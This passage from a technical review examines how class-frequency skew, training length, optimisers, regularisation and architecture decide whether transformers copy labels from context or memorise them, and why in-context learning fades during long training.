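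The proven bound on the time to learn rare items includes a term proportional to K² log K, so increasing the number of items from 100 to 200 multiplies that term by about 4.6. The model does eventually predict rare items as accurately as the dominant one.

The dominant item's head start here involves no stored label, unlike the memoriser's advantage in the gate model. If the rule changes, the model gives the new answer. High frequency can therefore speed up both memorising and copying, and it moves a class into the weights only if it speeds up memorising more, or if copying has a higher error in the long run.

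The proof may also exaggerate how much rare classes lag behind in copying. Because its items are at right angles, the model has to learn to match each one separately and could not match an item missing from training. The 2022 Omniglot networks copied labels for held-out characters almost as well as for familiar ones, so what they learned about matching common characters must have largely carried over to rare ones. Memorised labels don't carry over, since learning the label of γ doesn't help with ж, so a long tail of rare classes can keep copying useful after the common ones are in the weights.

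## How do the exponent and the number of rare classes set the balance?

Rare classes can keep copying useful only if they come up often enough to affect training. How often they come up depends on the exponent and the number of classes. Reddy varied both when training the two-layer attention network described earlier.

### Below 1, at 1 and above 1

In the experiments on the exponent, there were 1,024 classes, and one of the eight context pairs in each training sequence came from the query's class. Reddy distinguishes three cases:

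- Below 1, the outcome depends on the number of classes. If there are enough of them, memorising takes longer than learning to copy, and the network copies.
- At 1, the network memorises the common classes, while the many rare ones push it to learn copying as well.
- Above 1, the tail thins out so fast that rare classes add too little to the loss to drive in-context learning.

Reddy suggests that the network learns the two strategies independently, each at its own rate, until the loss is close to zero. Once the network can copy, it gets nearly every training sequence right, whatever the class, so almost no error is left to learn from and memorising stops. This would explain why the network did not memorise the rare classes even at an exponent of 1. It may have been able to memorise them, but it learned to copy first.

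In Nguyen and Reddy's kinetic theory, once copying has strength w, the error that drives memorising shrinks by a factor of about e^w. With w = 5, memorising slows down roughly 150-fold.

For the in-weights test, Reddy drew queries and context items in the same skewed proportions as the training data, so the query's class can turn up in the context by chance. With 1,024 classes and an exponent of 1, this should happen in about 17% of test sequences, and a network that copies from the context could answer those without having memorised anything. At steeper exponents this happens more often, but the network can't copy at those exponents anyway.

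### How much of the data the tail keeps

An illustrative calculation makes the three cases more concrete. Suppose there are 12,800 classes and a million training queries, and a network memorises a class once it has been the query 1,000 times. These numbers are round ones, not fitted to any network. The tail mass is then the share of queries that come from classes the network hasn't memorised by the end:

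| Exponent | Classes memorised | Tail mass left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 0.5 | About 19 | 97% |
| 1 | About 99 | 48% |
| 1.5 | About 52 | 10% |
| 2 | About 24 | 2.5% |

Of these five exponents, the network memorises the most classes at 1, but almost half of the queries still come from classes that it can label only from the context. With a steeper skew, it memorises fewer classes because more of the data go to classes it already knows. At an exponent of 2, the most common class is the query about 608,000 times, which is 607,000 more than the network needs to memorise it.

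The table depends only on the ratio of the million queries to the 1,000 exposures. The 2022 runs had 16 million sequences, so the table would describe them if a class needed 16,000 exposures. A threshold of 1,000 would be too low for those runs, because the network trained without skew showed no in-weights learning after about 1,250 queries per class.

The next table keeps the threshold at 1,000 exposures but changes the length of training or the number of classes. It again shows the tail mass left at the end:

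| Exponent | 12,800 classes, 100,000 queries | 12,800 classes, 10 million queries | 12,800 classes, 100 million queries | 1,600 classes, 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 61% | 0% | 69% |
| 1 | 72% | 25% | 2.5% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.4% |

We can call an exponent balanced if memorised and unmemorised classes each supply half of the queries. With 12,800 classes, the balanced exponent is about 1.2 for 100,000 queries, just under 1 for a million and about 0.66 for ten million. With 1,600 classes and a million queries, it is about 0.75. The balanced distribution is flatter when training is longer or there are fewer classes, so no single exponent is best for every experiment.

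With 100 million queries, unmemorised classes account for less than 5% of queries at every exponent. For the two flattest distributions in the table, the share is zero because every class has passed 1,000 exposures.

In the table, going from 1,600 to 12,800 classes raises the tail mass from 32% to 48% at an exponent of 1, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% at an exponent of 2. At an exponent of 2, even an infinite number of classes would leave it at 2.5%. A data set can therefore have a huge number of rare classes and still do very little to train a network to copy.

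### More classes without any skew

The experiments with equally frequent classes show the effect of the number of classes without skew. Chan and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, keeping 90% of the sequences bursty. In-context learning got stronger at each step and in-weights learning got weaker.

Each class appears less often when there are more of them, so Chan and colleagues also compared networks after the same number of exposures per class. The network with 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorise, so the number of exposures can't be the whole explanation. The freezing that Reddy describes is likely another reason, since the network with 1,600 classes was better at copying and so had less error left to learn from.

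Singh and colleagues instead held the amount of data fixed. They compared 12,800 classes of 20 images with 1,600 classes of 160 images, 256,000 image-label pairs either way. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly with 12,800 classes. They suggest this may be because each class appeared less often.

This comparison is a good test because the total variety of images was the same, but it doesn't completely isolate the number of classes. With 12,800 classes, the rotated and mirrored versions of a symmetrical character had conflicting labels, as described earlier. With 1,600 classes, all versions of a character presumably shared one label, so ambiguous labels could explain some of the difference.

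### Does skew decide whether copying appears, or only when?

In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, copying develops once the accumulated error signal reaches a threshold. They remark that if the exponent is 1 or less, rare items that the network hasn't memorised dominate the loss, so the accumulated signal grows without limit and copying must eventually develop. They didn't test this, since they measured memorisation only for equally frequent items.

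A short calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that the total signal may not depend on the exponent at all. Suppose the network memorises class r suddenly, once it has been the query c times. This takes about c/p(r) queries. Until then, the class adds p(r) to the signal per query on average, so its total contribution is

p(r) × c/p(r) = c.

A rare class gives a weaker signal for a longer time, and the two effects cancel out, so K classes together contribute cK whatever the exponent. With 12,800 classes and c = 1,000, the total is 12.8 million.

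The same cancellation occurs if the model memorises a class gradually rather than suddenly, as long as its error on that class depends only on how often the class has been the query and adds up to a finite total.

If so, the skew changes when copying appears rather than whether it does. After t queries, class r has contributed either its expected number of exposures, t × p(r), or c, whichever is smaller. If copying needs a total signal of one million, it appears at these points:

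| Exponent | Queries before copying appears | Classes memorised by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | None |
| 0.5 | 1.0 million | About 20 |
| 1 | 1.9 million | About 190 |
| 1.5 | 19 million | About 380 |
| 2 | 430 million | About 510 |

At an exponent of 1, copying takes less than twice as long to appear as it does with equal frequencies. By then, the network has memorised classes that supply 58% of the queries. If copying then stops further memorising, the network ends up with the common classes stored in its weights and a general ability to copy, as seen in the experiments. At an exponent of 2, copying takes about 430 times as long to appear as it does with equal frequencies.

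A 430-fold delay might explain why the earlier experiments found little or no in-context learning at an exponent of 2. Chen and colleagues compared networks only up to 100,000 steps. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, or 1.6 billion sequences, but stopped some early. If copying took four million sequences to learn when all classes were equally frequent, the delay would put it past the end of the longest runs.

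There are several reasons to be cautious about this explanation:

- The calculation assumes that every class needs the same number of exposures, regardless of what the network already knows. But in Nguyen and Reddy's measurements with equal frequencies, the total grew only as K^0.7, so each item needed fewer exposures when there were more items. If knowing the common classes similarly makes rare ones easier to memorise, the total for skewed data could be well below cK, and copying might never develop.
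- The theory assumes that the context contains exactly one match. In skewed data, a common class can appear several times in a context, which makes its label easier to copy.
- Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, could cancel a signal that arrives very slowly. The total would then matter less than the rate.

The failures at an exponent of 2 could be permanent or could reflect a very long delay, and the existing runs don't show which. A useful test would be to train at an exponent of 1.5, where the predicted delay is about 19-fold, short enough for an experimenter to wait out.

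Nguyen and Reddy's remark still holds in a slightly different setting, where the length of training is fixed and the number of classes keeps growing. The tail mass then approaches 100% for exponents of 1 or less, and settles at a lower value for exponents above 1. At exactly 1, it rises slowly. In the illustrative calculation, going from 12,800 classes to 1.28 million raises it from 48% to 67%. In this setting, unmemorised classes dominate the loss throughout a realistic training run, even though a long enough run would eventually cover them.

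### When the weights run out of room

A network can also fail to memorise a rare class because other associations take up its storage. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies this in a single d × d matrix W. Each item x has a random vector e_x and each label y has a random vector u_y. Storing a pair adds the product u_y e_xᵀ, multiplied by a weight q(x), to W. The label recalled for x is the y with the largest u_yᵀWe_x.

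Random vectors are only approximately at right angles, so each stored pair adds a little noise when the matrix recalls the others. The matrix recalls an item's label correctly only if the item's weight is large enough compared with this noise. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the weights are spread over common and rare items.

Cabannes and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the weights q(x) when there are infinitely many items and the exponent α is above 1. The best option is to store only about the d most common items, all with the same weight, which makes the error fall as d^(−(α−1)). If q(x) is instead proportional to frequency, the error falls only as d^(−(α−1)/(2α)). When α is 2, making the matrix ten times as wide reduces the error 10-fold with equal weights but only 1.8-fold with proportional weights.

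With proportional weights, the most common items interfere with recall of the rest. The matrix reliably stores only items up to a rank of roughly d^(1/(2α)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 1,000 and α = 2, that is about the first six items, compared with around 1,000 for equal weights. A network could therefore store common classes so strongly that it fails to recall a rare class it has seen many times.

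A limited amount of data adds a second error. After T examples, the share of new queries from items that have never appeared is of the order of T^(−(1−1/α)). With the best weights, the total is

error ≈ d^(−(α−1)) + T^(−(1−1/α)),

up to constants and logarithms. At an exponent of 2, the two terms are 1/d and 1/√T, so a wider matrix is of little use once d is much larger than √T. As the exponent approaches 1, both terms stop shrinking. This is the same boundary as for the tail mass. With unlimited classes and an exponent near 1, neither a larger memory nor more data makes much of a dent in the tail.

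The limit of about d items holds for fixed random vectors and simple weighted sums. It does not apply directly to a transformer, because networks can improve on both. When Cabannes and colleagues also trained the vectors, a matrix with d = 2 was enough to learn the labels of 100 items without error. There were only five labels, so training could place items with the same label close together.

Even with random vectors, a better choice of W stores far more. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp limit for the case where every item has its own label. The largest number of associations p satisfies p log p = d²/2, which gives about 350 for d = 64, the vector size in the 2022 transformer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that shallow transformers can come close to the best possible storage for facts. The whole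 2022 transformer had 12 layers and about 830,000 weights. A list of 12,800 different labels takes only about 175,000 bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight, though recognising handwriting takes up room too. The rare classes in the 2022 experiment were therefore probably missing because the network hadn't learned them, rather than because they didn't fit.

### The optimiser changes how fast the tail is learned

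The training method affects which weights q(x) a network ends up with. Cabannes and colleagues point out that a large batch contains each item in proportion to its frequency, so a single update stores items in roughly those proportions. With small batches and large steps, one appearance can be enough to store a rare item, but the same update may overwrite older ones. With small steps, little gets overwritten, but an item has to appear many times before the matrix recalls it. An experimenter can therefore change which classes the network memorises by adjusting the batch size and step size, while keeping the data the same.

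In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how much the choice of optimiser matters. Their model predicts the next word from the current one, with a vocabulary of d words. The r-th most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, and so does the r-th most frequent word to follow each word.

In ordinary gradient descent, the size of each change depends on the gradient, which is proportional to the word's frequency. Each step multiplies the error for the word at rank k by 1 − p_k/p₁, where p_k is that word's frequency and p₁ is the frequency of the most common word. The model learns the most common word almost at once, but at an exponent of 1, the error for the word at rank 1,000 shrinks by only 0.1% per step.

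With an exponent of 1 and a large vocabulary of d words, a fraction 1 − τ of the reducible loss remains after d^τ/2 steps, for τ between 0 and 1. With 10,000 words, each tenfold increase in training therefore removes only another quarter of the original reducible loss. Kunstner and Bach call an exponent of 1 the worst case for gradient descent, because the number of steps needed for a small error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. Flatter distributions need fewer steps because the rarest words are closer in frequency to the most common one. In steeper distributions, the few common words account for most of the loss, so the vocabulary size hardly matters.

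Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes every weight by the same amount. It is a common simplified stand-in for Adam, the optimiser that Singh and colleagues used. The weights for rare words now change as fast as those for common ones. But weights that are nearly right keep overshooting, so the steps have to be small.

Their formulas give these approximate numbers of steps for removing 90% of the reducible loss with 12,800 words:

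| Method | Exponent of 1 | Exponent of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1,700 | 15 |
| Sign descent | 130 | 160 |

Sign descent is about 13 times faster than gradient descent at an exponent of 1 and about ten times slower at 2. When Kunstner and Bach trained the model on real web text with 32,000 tokens, both methods came close to the predicted curves. So Adam-like methods have the largest advantage at the kind of skew that produced both in-context and in-weights learning.

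Muon, a newer optimiser, treats common and rare items even more equally. It splits the update to a weight matrix into independent directions and makes the update the same size in each. If each stored fact has its own direction and common facts have larger updates, this step removes the effect of frequency.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer with 160 million weights on questions about made-up biographies of more than 200,000 people, covering details such as birthdays and employers. How often each person appeared followed a power law. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most common people whether it was trained using gradient descent with momentum, Adam or Muon. On the rarest people, accuracy was low with gradient descent, higher with Adam, and much higher again with Muon.

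They also analysed a single update in a simple memory where a fifth of the facts supply 80% of the data. A common fact is then 16 times as frequent as a rare one, and gradient descent raises its score 16 times as much. With 12,800 facts, a common fact needs a score of about 11.7 to reach a probability of 90%. At that point, a rare fact has a score of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.016%, twice what guessing would give. With Muon, the rare fact would also reach about 90%. Adam's result depends on how the vectors for different facts overlap, and can be close to that of gradient descent or Muon.

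If a model learns the rare classes faster, fewer queries should depend on the context, which should weaken the pressure to copy from it. But an optimiser that speeds up memorising may also speed up copying. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from ordinary language modelling, where they used Muon for some parts of the network and Adam for the rest. The validation loss was 3.92 with Adam alone and 3.57 with Muon for all the attention and feed-forward matrices. It was 3.89 with Muon only for the matrices that determine where attention goes, and 3.59 with Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the matrices that carry content.

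Muon therefore did little for the matching step, which an induction head needs, and a lot for the parts that store facts. This suggests Muon would favour memorising overall. The evidence is far from conclusive, because an induction head also uses the content matrices to copy a label, and the biography questions tested only stored facts.

In-context and in-weights learning seem able to coexist with either Adam or plain gradient descent. Singh and colleagues found both at an exponent of 1 using Adam, and Reddy found both at the same exponent using plain gradient descent. Their networks and tasks differed too much to show whether the choice of optimizer changes the best exponent.

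### Is the match with language a coincidence?

Chan and colleagues call the match between their best exponent and that of natural languages intriguing but also coincidental. They tried only a handful of exponents, so the evidence for the exact value is coarse. Finding both abilities at 1 and only one of them at 0 and 3 doesn't show whether the best value is 1, 0.8 or 1.3.

Small differences in the exponent may well matter. In the illustrative calculation with 12,800 classes and a million queries, raising the exponent from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the tail mass from 61% to 37%. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) treats the exponent of language as exactly 1 and any deviation as a minor correction. This simplification is reasonable for many purposes, but not for predicting how much a network will memorise.

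Real text deviates by this much. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.08 for human text with a vocabulary of 31,204. After ten generations of training a LLaMA-2 model on model-written text, the exponent was 0.82 and the vocabulary 14,209. The tail mass would be about 43% for the human text and 72% for the model-written text, assuming a million queries and the same threshold of 1,000 exposures.

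Still, there is good reason to expect both abilities near an exponent of 1, because each tenfold step down the ranking carries about the same share of the data there. This usually leaves plenty of data on both sides of the line between memorised and unmemorised classes, wherever it falls. In the illustrative calculation with 12,800 classes, 1 is the only one of the five exponents at which memorised and unmemorised classes each supply at least a quarter of the queries throughout the range from 100,000 to ten million queries. After 100,000 queries, the network has memorised nothing at an exponent of 0.5, while at 1.5 the unmemorised classes already supply only 22% of the queries.

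The exact match between the best exponent and that of language is probably a coincidence, because the best exponent shifts with the number of classes, the length of training and probably the optimiser. But there is probably a reason that a distribution like that of language works over a wide range of conditions. An exponent close to 1 would be a good choice for an experimenter who knew nothing about the network or the training length.

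## Does the coexistence last as training continues?

A network can lose in-context learning after acquiring it, even while its training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this transience. The 2022 experiments ended at step 500,000, so a network that had both kinds of learning at that point might have lost in-context learning if training had continued.

In 2023, Singh and colleagues repeated the 2022 set-up and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. Their main runs used 1,600 equally frequent classes and only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy peaked after step 500,000 and then declined, while the in-weights score slowly rose. The decline was not visible in the training loss, which fell throughout.

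In-context learning had already faded somewhat in the 2022 experiments, in runs with fewer bursty sequences. That was less surprising, because non-bursty sequences require recall. In the 2023 runs, copying from context could solve every training sequence, yet the network gradually relied on it less.

Repeated sequences don't explain the change, because the longest runs used only 1.6 billion of about 10^27 possible training sequences. But there were only 32,000 different images, so each was the query about 50,000 times in a full run, and the network had plenty of opportunity to memorise it.

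How quickly in-context learning declined depended on the data and the network. More classes and wider vectors each gave a higher peak and a slower decline. Going from 10 to 20 images per class raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Adding layers had no consistent effect. When Singh and colleagues replaced the images with clusters of word vectors from Llama language models, in-context learning faded sooner. It faded in all eight of these data sets, although with one random starting point it never appeared.

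### The Zipfian runs

Singh and colleagues compared three exponents, again using only bursty sequences:

| Exponent | In-context learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Appears, then fades |
| 1 | Peaks much later, then fades slowly |
| 2 | Never appears |

The network had both in-context and in-weights learning at a Zipf exponent of 1 if training stopped at the right time. Singh and colleagues knew of no other effective way to get both. Choosing when to stop requires running an in-context test during training, because the loss doesn't show the right time.

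They also concluded that a moderate skew delays but does not prevent the loss of in-context learning. The evidence for this is weaker than for equal frequencies. At an exponent of 1, in-context learning declined so slowly that the network would have needed more training to lose it completely, and each condition had only two random seeds.

### Why a finite tail may only delay the loss

Bryan Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect a delay. If the set of classes is fixed, each rare class keeps appearing until the network has seen enough examples to memorise it.

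Their Omniglot experiment fits this account. In all three runs, the transformer could copy labels for the rare characters early in training but lost this ability within 100,000 steps. However, 10% of the contexts did not help with the query, which also favoured memorisation.

We can estimate the delay with the earlier illustrative threshold of 1,000 appearances as the query. For the rarest of 12,800 classes, reaching that threshold takes this long:

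| Exponent | Queries needed | Steps, with 32 sequences each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 million | 400,000 |
| 0.5 | 25 million | 800,000 |
| 1 | 128 million | 4 million |
| 1.5 | 3.8 billion | 117 million |
| 2 | 270 billion | 8.4 billion |

With an exponent of 1, memorising the rarest classes therefore takes ten times as long as it does with equal frequencies. The real delay could be much longer, since copying slows down memorising. With an exponent of 2, the rarest classes would stay unmemorised in any realistic run, but they account for too few queries to matter much.

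The outcome could be different if new classes kept appearing in the tail. With unlimited classes, the share of queries from unmemorised classes shrinks at the rate given earlier for unseen items, T^(−(1−1/α)). A hundred times more training then cuts this share tenfold at a Zipf exponent α of 2, but only by about a third at 1.1. At 1.1, the network would keep encountering unfamiliar classes throughout any feasible training run. If every class in the data were new, memorising would never help.

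Repeated exposure during training explains how a network becomes able to memorise the labels of rare classes, but not why it stops copying labels from context. On bursty sequences, the memorised and copied labels agree, so the network could keep both strategies. For it to lose one, that strategy must have some further disadvantage or the two must compete.

### Experiments in which copying persisted

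Some networks don't lose in-context learning. Reddy's simulations with the two-layer attention network showed no fading. Bryan Chan and colleagues ran long tests in which the context always helped and the items had no added noise. On artificial data, their transformer was still copying after millions of steps. On Omniglot, its in-context learning got worse after a few million steps but never vanished.

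The artificial task again had a single context pair, which always had the right label, so the network didn't have to match the query to a pair. In the Omniglot version, the context had two pairs, and only one came from the query's class. Bryan Chan and colleagues suggest that in-context learning fades when it ends up less accurate than in-weights learning. If so, how hard it is to copy the right label would matter. But they could not check this directly, because even a network trained only on helpful contexts may memorise.

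The last measurement in a training run doesn't always show the final outcome. In 2025, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers on 12,800 classes of five images each. In-context learning appeared, faded and then came back. They avoided drawing conclusions about the final state of these networks and mainly studied attention-only networks, whose behaviour was more stable.

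### Weight decay on the copying circuit

Nguyen and Reddy explain fading by weight decay. In their kinetic model, w is the strength of the copied label. Once copying has developed, the loss is approximately

c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2.

λ is the size of the penalty on w. The number c₃ is the average of e^(−m), where m is the memorising part's score in favour of the correct label. If the network has memorised nothing, m is 0 and c₃ is 1. If it has memorised every label with 99% confidence, c₃ is about 0.01.

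The first term rewards strong copying and the second penalises it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of w at which they balance:

we^w = c₃/λ

With λ = 0.001, w is about 5.2 before the network has memorised anything. It falls to 3.4 when c₃ reaches 0.1 and to 1.7 when c₃ reaches 0.01. Copying fades because memorising makes it less useful, while the penalty for a large w stays the same. It fades slowly because the network memorises slowly once copying is strong. Without the penalty, w keeps growing, though ever more slowly, and copying never fades.

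The formula also suggests that an endless tail of new classes could keep copying strong despite weight decay, although Nguyen and Reddy don't discuss this case. An unmemorised class has an m of about 0, so c₃ can't fall below roughly the share of queries that come from such classes. If that share stays at 10% and λ is 0.001, w stays at 3.4 or more. For a new item on which the memorising part is neutral, the network would then give the copied label a probability of about 97%.

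Nguyen and Reddy's transformer lost in-context learning when they penalised its attention weights more heavily than its feed-forward weights. Singh and colleagues' 2023 results were partly consistent with this. In-context learning still faded when they applied weight decay only to the attention layers, but it faded less when they applied it only to the feed-forward layers or the image network, where memorised labels are more likely to be.

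But in-context learning also faded in the 2023 runs without weight decay, which the formula can't explain. Nguyen and Reddy note that the effects of regularisation on different circuits are hard to separate in larger networks.

Nguyen and Reddy's model also shows how a low in-context score can overstate how much copying ability a network has lost. Once a network has memorised its training labels confidently, it may also give confident but arbitrary labels to new items, and about half of these are wrong in a two-label task. They estimate that an in-weights loss of 0.01 corresponds to an in-context loss of about 2.3. Part of the poor score then comes from memorisation interfering with copying, even if the copying part of the network still works to some extent.

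### Imperfect matches

Singh and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2023, which doesn't require weight decay. Attention is "soft", meaning it always gives some weight to positions that don't match. Suppose a query attends only to the eight labels in the context, three of which are correct. If the correct labels have attention scores 3 higher than the others, 7.7% of the attention still goes to the others. With a difference of 6, this falls to 0.4%, but no finite difference makes it zero.

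The training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the correct label, so even a small leftover error can matter after millions of steps. A memorised label doesn't depend on finding a match in the context and could eventually give a lower loss. This was at first a conjecture, but the group tested a closely related idea in its 2025 study.

Singh and colleagues made the matching context image identical to the query, instead of a different image of the same character. This made matching easier, while memorising stayed as hard as before because each class still had 20 images. In-context learning then persisted in their two-layer transformer. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer with eight context pairs, although the same network trained without this change hadn't fully lost the ability in that time either.

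Attention stays soft even when items match exactly, so the variation between images seems to be an important part of the problem. That variation could explain much of the disagreement between studies. Reddy's items had almost no within-class variation in the usual setting, Nguyen and Reddy used exact copies, and the artificial task of Bryan Chan and colleagues didn't require the network to match items at all. Copying persisted in all three cases unless the researchers penalised the attention weights. The studies differ in other ways, including network size and length of training, so this comparison isn't a controlled test.

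Training on exact matches preserves copying, but it doesn't necessarily preserve a balance between copying and memory. On the swapped-label test described earlier, the two-layer network trained this way ended up following the context almost every time.

### Two strategies that share a circuit

The 2025 study also looked at what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Singh and colleagues call the replacement "context-constrained in-weights learning", a strategy in which the network can use its stored associations only when the correct label is somewhere in the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network had both this strategy and ordinary in-context learning.

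The second layer does almost the same thing in both strategies. It finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. The difference is in the first layer:

- For in-context learning, each label attends to the image before it, and the two layers form an induction head.
- For the later strategy, each label attends to itself. The second layer picks the label that the query's class had in training, whatever image stands beside it now.

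Singh and colleagues combined parts of the network from different points in training. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some point, the balance between the strategies stopped changing. The switch therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer, where the two strategies compete for the same attention heads.

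The two strategies help each other in the second layer. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, so that only in-context learning could work, and its learning stalled on a long plateau. When they gave the network the second layer from the end of an ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, it learned quickly. In-context learning was therefore easier to acquire when the data also allowed the strategy that would later replace it. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

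That second layer came from a network that had once learned in context, which might have left useful traces in it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on the later strategy. These also worked, but only when taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier ones weren't developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialised.

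Timing also matters in the opposite direction. Singh and colleagues continued training networks on ordinary bursty sequences from various stages of learning the later strategy. The networks from early stages learned in context for a while, but those from late stages never did. This could help explain why in-context learning never appeared at an exponent of 2, since the network has many chances to memorise the common classes early on. However, the classes in this experiment were equally frequent. A network trained on strongly skewed data might know its common classes very well and still have an undeveloped strategy for the rest.

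The later strategy can develop without in-context learning, though. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to previous positions, in-context learning never appeared, but the later strategy developed almost as usual.

### A small model of the race

Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with four vectors: a, b, c and d. The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's role in copying, and d for its role in the later strategy. Starred vectors are the correct values, and ⊗ multiplies every combination of entries. The loss is

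(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + κ‖a⊗d‖²,

where

- E₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖², the error of copying
- E₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖², the error of the later strategy.

Either strategy can lower the loss, because the two errors multiply each other. In the simulation, a had 20 entries and d had 160, so copying developed first. But perfect copying reduces the first factor only to μ = 0.1, so some pressure to learn d remains. Once d is correct, E₂ is zero and copying no longer helps. The last term, with κ = 0.1, penalises a and d being nonzero at the same time, so a shrinks back to zero.

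With μ set to zero, copying came first and stayed. This result led Singh and colleagues to look for data on which copying would do as well as the later strategy in the long run, which is why they ran the experiment with identical images. The model doesn't predict how long the process takes in a real network, and it doesn't include class frequencies. In Zipfian data, d would stand for many associations that develop at very different speeds.

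### Penalising large weights

In 2023, Singh and colleagues tried to prevent in-context learning from fading with L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum of the squared weights times a chosen strength. Increasing the strength flattened the decline, and at some settings they saw no fading over the whole run. Copying seems to need smaller weights overall than memorising many labels. At strengths above 0.0001, the penalty hampered learning more generally, and in-context learning faded again.

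This method doesn't preserve both abilities. In-weights learning became transient at some strengths, and the networks that kept in-context learning had little or no in-weights learning. The depth-growth method of Kapl and colleagues, described earlier, similarly preserves in-context learning at the expense of in-weights learning.

### Resetting the word vectors

Anand and colleagues tried to keep both abilities by making a network periodically forget what it had stored about individual words. They used their part-of-speech task with 10,000 words, 10% of which could be either nouns or adjectives. They tested in-context learning with words whose random vectors the network had never seen.

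With ordinary training, the network learned to handle unseen words and then lost this ability at every exponent. At most exponents, it still made some use of the context for familiar words. At an exponent of 1.5, it eventually stopped doing this too, and did badly on rare words. Its overall accuracy stayed high because rare words seldom came up.

Anand and colleagues found a likely cause in the word vectors. All words started with random vectors, but during ordinary training the vectors for nouns and adjectives moved far from these and formed two separate groups. An unseen word still had a random vector, so it differed from what the later layers usually received.

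They compared two ways of resetting the vectors:

- With *active forgetting*, they replaced all word vectors with new random ones every 1,000 steps. The network became nearly perfect on unseen words at every exponent they tested, but it could no longer build up lasting memories of individual words.
- With *temporary forgetting*, they stopped the resets partway through training. The network could then memorise common words while still using the context for rare and unseen ones.

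Temporary forgetting produced both in-context and in-weights learning at every tested Zipf exponent of 1 or more, after a search for the best reset schedule. Stopping the resets later made the network rely more on context for familiar words, so the schedule also gave some control over the balance between the two.

The method also worked on a version of the 2022 labelling task in which each of 1,600 items had a single learned vector instead of 20 handwritten images. Anand and colleagues reset the vectors every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps. At exponents of about 1, 2 and 3, the network could still copy labels for unseen items and kept about 90% of its in-weights learning for common ones. Resetting can therefore produce both abilities at exponents where ordinary training does not. It is less clear whether the abilities would last for tens of millions of steps after the resets stop.

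In the part-of-speech task at an exponent of 1.5, strengthening L2 regularisation by increasing weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect on the problem with unseen words.

Anand and colleagues also adapted their method to GPT-2 large, a pretrained language model. They trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, giving about 10% of the tokens random vectors during each step and restoring the original vectors afterward. They tested the model on arguments of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are…", where it had to prefer Z to Y. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7%. With ordinary letters, it fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%.

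### Separating the context from the query

Chen and colleagues changed the architecture instead. They argue that an ordinary transformer has trouble keeping both abilities because it mixes information about the query and the context in the same vectors. Their design, CoQE, processes the two separately:

1. An image network turns the query into a vector without using the context.
2. Each label has a stored vector in the weights, learned during training.
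3. A transformer reads the context and produces a new vector for each label that appears there.
4. These new vectors temporarily replace the stored ones for those labels.
5. The network compares the query's vector with the vector of every label and picks the best match.

If the context gives the label 1 to a new character, the network can build a new vector for 1 from those examples. It can still use the stored vector for the correct label if that label isn't in the context. The design builds in much of the copy-or-recall rule that the 2022 network did not follow consistently.

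Separating the two wasn't enough by itself. During training, the vectors from the context gradually became no more useful than the stored ones, and in-context learning disappeared. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the scores that the network computed with the context-based vectors. The average size of the noise at the start of training strongly affected the results:

| Average noise at the start | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
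|---|---|---|
| No noise | 55% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% |
| 5 | 91% | 89% |
| 7 | 88% | 78% |
| 9 | 86% | 73% |

Chen and colleagues used a value of 5 in their other experiments. They varied the Zipf exponent, the proportion of bursty sequences and the size of the network. CoQE did well on both tests throughout, unlike ordinary transformers. L2 regularisation and the random-vector method that Anand and colleagues used for GPT-2 did worse than an ordinary transformer in this comparison.

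CoQE also had higher in-context accuracy than an ordinary transformer on the Llama word vectors, between 65% and 80% compared with chance. CoQE's in-weights accuracy was between 94% and 97%, about two or three percentage points lower than the ordinary transformer's.

In the image experiments, CoQE's in-context accuracy dipped slightly between steps 10,000 and 30,000 and then recovered. Chen and colleagues report its scores after 100,000 steps, but the longest runs in 2023 were 500 times as long. The scores show that one design can support both in-context and in-weights learning over a range of exponents, though a slow decline like the one at an exponent of 1 could easily begin after step 100,000.

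## Do language models and people divide learning the same way?

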